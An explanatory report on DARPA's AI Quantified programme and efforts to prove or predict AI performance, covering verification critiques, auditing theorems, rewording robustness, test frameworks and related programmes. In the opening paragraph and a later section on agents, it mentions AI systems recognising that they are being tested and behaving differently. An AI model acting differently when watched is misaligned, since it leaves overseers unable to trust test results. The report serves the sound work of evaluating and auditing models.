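The assumptions behind a guarantee may fail once people start using the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is probably low under the same conditions, but the estimate might no longer hold if other drivers learned to behave more aggressively around such cars. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently in use. To rely less on the resemblance between test and use, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers write a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification within that model.

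Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can write such a model. Formal verification works by deduction from a complete set of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* said that one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A defender of verification replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Another commenter, who favours designing ordinary code this way, still found the proposals that Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic".

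AIQ is less exposed to this objection because it seeks guarantees about a model's answers rather than their effects on the world. Proving that a model correctly translates 95% of some class of messages would not require a theory of chemistry. It would still require an assumption about which messages will arrive, and it would not establish what happens when an officer acts on a mistranslated one.

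Another difficulty, which also arose with the HACMS camera application, is that "correct" may have no formal definition. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* described a neural network that had learned to add. Researchers extracted its method as ordinary computer code and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Unlike addition, a good intelligence summary has no exact definition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, because when a system has to verify the meaning of its own output, even simplified versions of the task are NP-complete. This suggests that the hardest cases are intractable, though it would not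 prevent engineers from verifying easier ones.

Probabilistic guarantees partly avoid the need for a formal definition of a correct answer. The Hoeffding bound requires only that somebody mark each answer right or wrong, which a panel of experienced analysts could do. The guarantee would then cover how often the panel approves the answers, including answers that are wrong in ways the analysts don't notice.

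Finally, a bound can be true but too loose to be useful. A standard way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. If each of 30 layers can at most double the difference between two inputs, the product is about a billion, which allows almost any change in the output. The true constant may be far smaller, but it is hard to find. The standard attention layers in language models have no finite constant unless engineers limit the size of the inputs.

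Tighter bounds usually require stronger assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two detectors each fail once in a hundred cases, and fail independently, both will fail only once in ten thousand. But two cameras in the same fog do not fail independently. In its call, DARPA asks for theorems about the limits of generalisation as well as its possibility, which leaves room for negative results. If a team proved that no practical test could establish a model's reliability on some class of problems, the Pentagon would at least know not to trust test scores for those problems.

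## AI Quantified in practice, 2025–2026: teams, tests and results

AIQ seems to have started four to six months after January 2025, the date DARPA had given bidders. Kitware's contract began in May 2025, and in the abstract of his July 2026 keynote, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Shafto promised to take stock "after one year". The first 18-month phase should therefore end between November 2026 and January 2027.

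### The teams

Kitware leads the testing under a $3.7 million TA2 contract, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), which also mentions "a large number of performer teams". The funding acknowledgements in the teams' papers are the best evidence of who they are. For example, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) credit an AIQ award in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*.

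In their study of reworded questions, Faghih and colleagues also credit AIQ. One of them, Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, shares a $1.8 million DARPA award with Furong Huang, also at Maryland, and Andrew Wilson of New York University. Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* does not mention AIQ, but it lists the project's first aim as keeping answers stable when questions are reworded, so this is very probably the same project. The team also wants to find out what makes models succeed on tasks outside their training, and to protect them from malicious prompts.

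Wei Hu of the University of Michigan has $3 million from DARPA to study how language models combine skills, with collaborators at Princeton and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, according to the University of Michigan's *$3 million DARPA funding for research on emergent capabilities in language models* (2025). The money probably comes from AIQ, though this is inferred from the subject of the research, which matches AIQ's goal of predicting performance on combinations of skills.

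### A theorem about telling models apart

Helm, Ohata and Priebe consider an auditor who can send questions to a model but cannot look inside it. The auditor wants to know something the supplier has not disclosed, such as whether the training data included sensitive material. The auditor also has a collection of similar models for which the answer is known.

The auditor asks every model the same m questions. To measure how far apart two models' answers are, the auditor uses an embedding, a program that turns text into a list of numbers. A standard technique places the models as points on a map, so that models with similar answers lie close together. A classifier learns where each kind of model tends to lie on the map and labels the new model based on its position.

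Some questions are much more informative than others. To express this, Helm and colleagues write the squared distance between the answers of models f and f′ to a question q as a sum:

d²(q; f, f′) = α₁(q)φ₁(f, f′) + … + αᵣ(q)φᵣ(f, f′).

Each term stands for one direction in which the models can differ, such as their exposure to political texts. The factor α measures how strongly the question probes that direction, and φ measures how much the two models differ along it. A question about photosynthesis might have an α of zero for politics. The symbol ρ denotes the share of questions whose α is zero for a given direction.

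Suppose that the two kinds of model are equally common, that the auditor draws the m questions at random, and that n models have known labels. The theorem then states that, for large enough n,

P(even the best classifier does no better than chance) ≤ ρ₁ᵐ + … + ρᵣᵐ + γ(n),

where γ(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The idea behind the first part is simple. The auditor misses a direction only if all m questions are useless for it, which has probability ρᵐ, and the chance of missing at least one direction is no more than the sum of these. With one direction and 70% of questions useless, ten questions leave a 2.8% chance of failure and twenty leave 0.08%.

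The proof assumes that at least some questions probe each direction and that the embedding does not erase the difference between the two kinds of model. These assumptions are mild, but γ(n) is a bigger problem because, as Helm and colleagues point out, for any fixed number of labelled models there are cases in which a classifier performs close to chance. An auditor therefore can't give a value for γ(n) without assuming more about how the models are distributed on the map.

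"Better than chance" is also a weak standard, since a classifier that is right 51% of the time meets it. Helm and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, that the classifier's error rate comes close to the lowest possible. This theorem requires an embedding that never gives two different answers the same numbers, a condition that real embeddings meet only approximately.

They first tested the theory on simulated models. The bound held when they had enough labelled models. With ten directions and only 100 models, however, the classifier did no better than chance in about half the runs, no matter how many questions it used. A hundred models cannot cover the 1,024 possible combinations of ten yes-or-no traits. An auditor who ignored γ(n) would have calculated a failure rate of at most 0.8% with twenty questions.

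The tests on real language models covered three kinds of audit:

- **Training data:** 100 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, half of them trained further on data that included questions about politics and government.
- **Hidden instructions:** 100 configurations of Mistral Small, half of them with an instruction to favour natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice.
- **Restricted documents:** 120 configurations of Ministral 8B that answered questions about a fictional company, some with access to confidential finance or personnel files.

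In each case, failures became rarer with each extra question at about the rate predicted from the estimated ρ. The measured curves lay below the bound because hardly any question is completely useless, and even those the researchers had chosen as irrelevant let the classifier do better than chance. The method also picked out informative questions without being told the subject, though its choices matched the researchers' own only weakly (0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the restricted documents audit, ten questions from the group it selected brought the error close to zero, while about twenty from the other group left it above 10%.

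These results are encouraging for AIQ's aim of assessing models from outside. But the curve the researchers compared with their measurements used an estimated ρ and left out γ(n), so it was a prediction and not yet a guarantee. The theorem also doesn't predict how many questions a model will answer correctly, which is what most of AIQ's users would want to know.

*Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (Browder, Duh and colleagues, 2026), which Priebe also co-wrote, applies the same kind of map to machine translation from English into Zulu. It may not be AIQ work. Its mathematical guarantee is that the estimated map approaches the true one as the models answer each question more times, but this gives no error margin for any particular number of answers. The experiments are exploratory. In one, the researchers picked four English sentences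 at random, found the ten new sentences nearest the middle of the region they enclosed, and checked whether the machine translations of those ten fell in the region enclosed by the human translations of the four. On average, about 5.5 of the ten did. The translation system therefore preserves some of the geometric relationships between the sentences' meanings, but this wouldn't help a user decide whether to trust a given translation.

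### What a guarantee about rewording might look like

Faghih and colleagues' study defines quantities that a theorem could bound, though it has no theorem itself. "Reliable capability" is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording, and "maximum capability" is the share that it answers correctly in at least one. The researchers switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so any difference came from the wording. In the worst case, 47% of the question sets contained conflicting verdicts. Models could recover some of the lost answers by paraphrasing the question themselves.

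On school maths, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 percentage points of average accuracy, and the strongest lost about as much as the weakest. If sensitivity to wording were the only cause, the stronger models should have lost less, since they were steadier in other respects. Some rewordings may have changed the problem itself, as the human checks suggest a few did, and no model can solve a problem that is missing a number it needs. The accuracy of GPT-4.1's majority answer, which one bad rewording can seldom change, fell only from 94.0% to 93.6%, while its average accuracy fell to 89.7%.

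Feizi, Huang and Wilson plan to develop a technique called smoothing. In image recognition, smoothing usually means running a model on many slightly altered copies of a picture and taking the majority verdict, which is provably stable under small changes to the picture. The Hoeffding bound gives a simple equivalent for text. If a model answers a question and then gives the same answer to 90 out of 100 random rewordings from a paraphrasing program, a tester can be 95% confident that the model would give that answer to at least 78% of the rewordings the program produces.

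This guarantee applies to a single question, which is what an officer with one decision to make would want. It requires neither a measure of distance between sentences nor access to the model's internals. But it does not cover rewordings that the program would never produce, and the model may be consistently wrong.

### How MAGNET tests a theory

*MAGNET*, which Kitware presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS AI conference in December 2025, describes a prototype. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, it tests claims about models rather than the models themselves. A theorist enters a claim on an evaluation card, which records the assumptions, constraints and prediction. MAGNET then runs the experiment the card describes and compares the outcome with the prediction.

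Helm and colleagues' theorem shows how this might work. The card would specify the models, the pool of questions, how questions are drawn at random, and a prediction, such as that a classifier using ten questions will fail to beat chance at most 2.8% of the time. MAGNET would draw ten questions, train the classifier, test it on models it had not seen, and record whether it beat chance. After repeating this several hundred times, it would compare the share of failures with 2.8%. Kitware calls the card a "contract" between developers and evaluators. Its main benefit is probably that it prevents theorists from reinterpreting a claim after seeing the results.

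These experiments can refute a bound more easily than they can confirm one. Forty failures in 500 independent runs would be strong evidence against a bound of 2.8%, which allows for about 14. But if the bound is 0.08%, even 500 runs without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. A very loose bound will pass every test, so evaluators also need to check how close the bound is to the observed failure rate.

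Kitware also plans to generate difficult problems from outside a theory's usual domain. If a theorem assumes that new questions come from the same source as the old ones, failures on these problems show users how quickly it becomes useless when that assumption fails, but do not refute it.

### The Seoul workshop and the use of Lean

On 10 July 2026, AIQ researchers and others met in Seoul for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Several of the organisers work on AIQ, including Brian Hu of Kitware. According to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), the conference chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals, and this one accepted more than 100 papers. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (Hu, Bottman and colleagues, 2026) lists accepted papers by Ohata, Priebe and Helm, but acceptance does not make a paper part of AIQ.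 The keynote speakers listed in ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026) include Tamara Broderick of MIT, Mengdi Wang of Princeton and Cozmin Ududec, who leads the science of evaluation team at the UK AI Security Institute.

Shafto's assessment had hardly changed since 2024. He wrote in his abstract that there was "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He said he would point out promising avenues, but the abstract contains no results, and Kitware's account of the workshop includes no scores against AIQ's 5% target.

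Kitware reports that he presented recent work in which AI translates theories into Lean. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write definitions and proofs so precisely that a small program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the premises, barring a bug in the checker. Such checking would be useful to AIQ because errors in long derivations are easy to miss, and because other teams can build on a checked result without rechecking the proof.

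Lean could confirm that Helm and colleagues' bound follows from their assumptions, but only experiments can show whether those assumptions are true of a real model. These include whether a suspect model resembles the labelled ones and whether an embedding preserves the difference the auditor is looking for. The verified compiler CompCert had the same weakness, since its proof relied on a hardware model that contained errors.

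Someone also has to check that the formal theorem means what the theorist intended. An AI system might make an assumption too strong when translating it, and so prove a theorem that applies to almost no real model. If it introduced two contradictory assumptions, Lean would accept a proof of any statement.

### From small models to agents

Helm and colleagues' theorem does not depend on a model's size, so it applies to the leading closed models of late 2026 if its assumptions hold. The hard part is getting the labelled collection. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot has hidden instructions can often make hundreds of variants by giving the underlying model different instructions. But to detect sensitive training data, the auditor needs versions of the model trained with and without that data, and for a closed model perhaps only the developer can make them.

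A pattern measured in small models is less likely than a theorem to carry over to other models. Faghih and colleagues found large differences in consistency even among models from 2025 and earlier. A formula that fitted Llama's failures would need new tests on each generation of models.

Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are harder still. Helm and colleagues treat each question separately and assume that the model's answers to it come from a fixed distribution. But an agent that edits files or sends messages changes the situation it faces next. Errors also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

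An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). If recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour, the Hoeffding bound doesn't apply to its test results.

### expMath

Shafto also runs Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), which aims to build an AI collaborator that speeds up mathematics by orders of magnitude. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025) calls for systems that can break a problem into lemmas, the intermediate results from which a theorem follows, and translate between ordinary mathematical writing and a formal language such as Lean. Evaluators might test these systems by removing a lemma from a published paper and having the system supply and prove it. The target is to succeed on 90% of problems,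 a hundred times faster than a graduate student working by hand. The first cohort has thirteen teams, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*.

In spring 2025 Shafto said on one of his slides that OpenAI's o1 failed at basic mathematics, The Register reported. DARPA argued in its call that progress would require advances beyond the statistical approaches of current language models. As an example of how slow proving can be, it cited Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had a gap that took more than a year to repair.

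AI has advanced much faster than this suggested. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The company published the proof in September 2026. NYU Tandon had estimated that an expert needs between a day and several weeks to formalise a single page. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which DARPA had named under one of expMath's three test subjects.

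Shafto may have been right about o1, but its failures were a poor predictor of what AI would do 18 months later. Proofs are becoming easy to write and check, so more of AIQ's work will probably be finding assumptions that real models satisfy.

### AI Forge

DARPA began a broader effort in January 2026 by bringing together eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. The result was AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which DARPA had also planned to work with on AIQ.

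University teams will do the research using computing power and models from the companies. This access could ease the shortage of evidence about closed models. NSF gave universities until 22 June 2026 to describe what they could offer. It planned to launch a forum that summer, under a non-profit organisation, to fund and manage the projects.

One research challenge in DARPA's *AI Forge* is to build tests whose results "credibly predict an AI agent's performance". Like Shafto, *AI Forge* says that current benchmarks do not do this, but it proposes a different remedy. Testers would put agents in realistic scenarios and disrupt them on purpose, keep changing the tests so that models cannot learn them, and estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. The results would be empirical evidence rather than a theorem, and would form part of a wider case for deployment, along with monitoring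 and containment.
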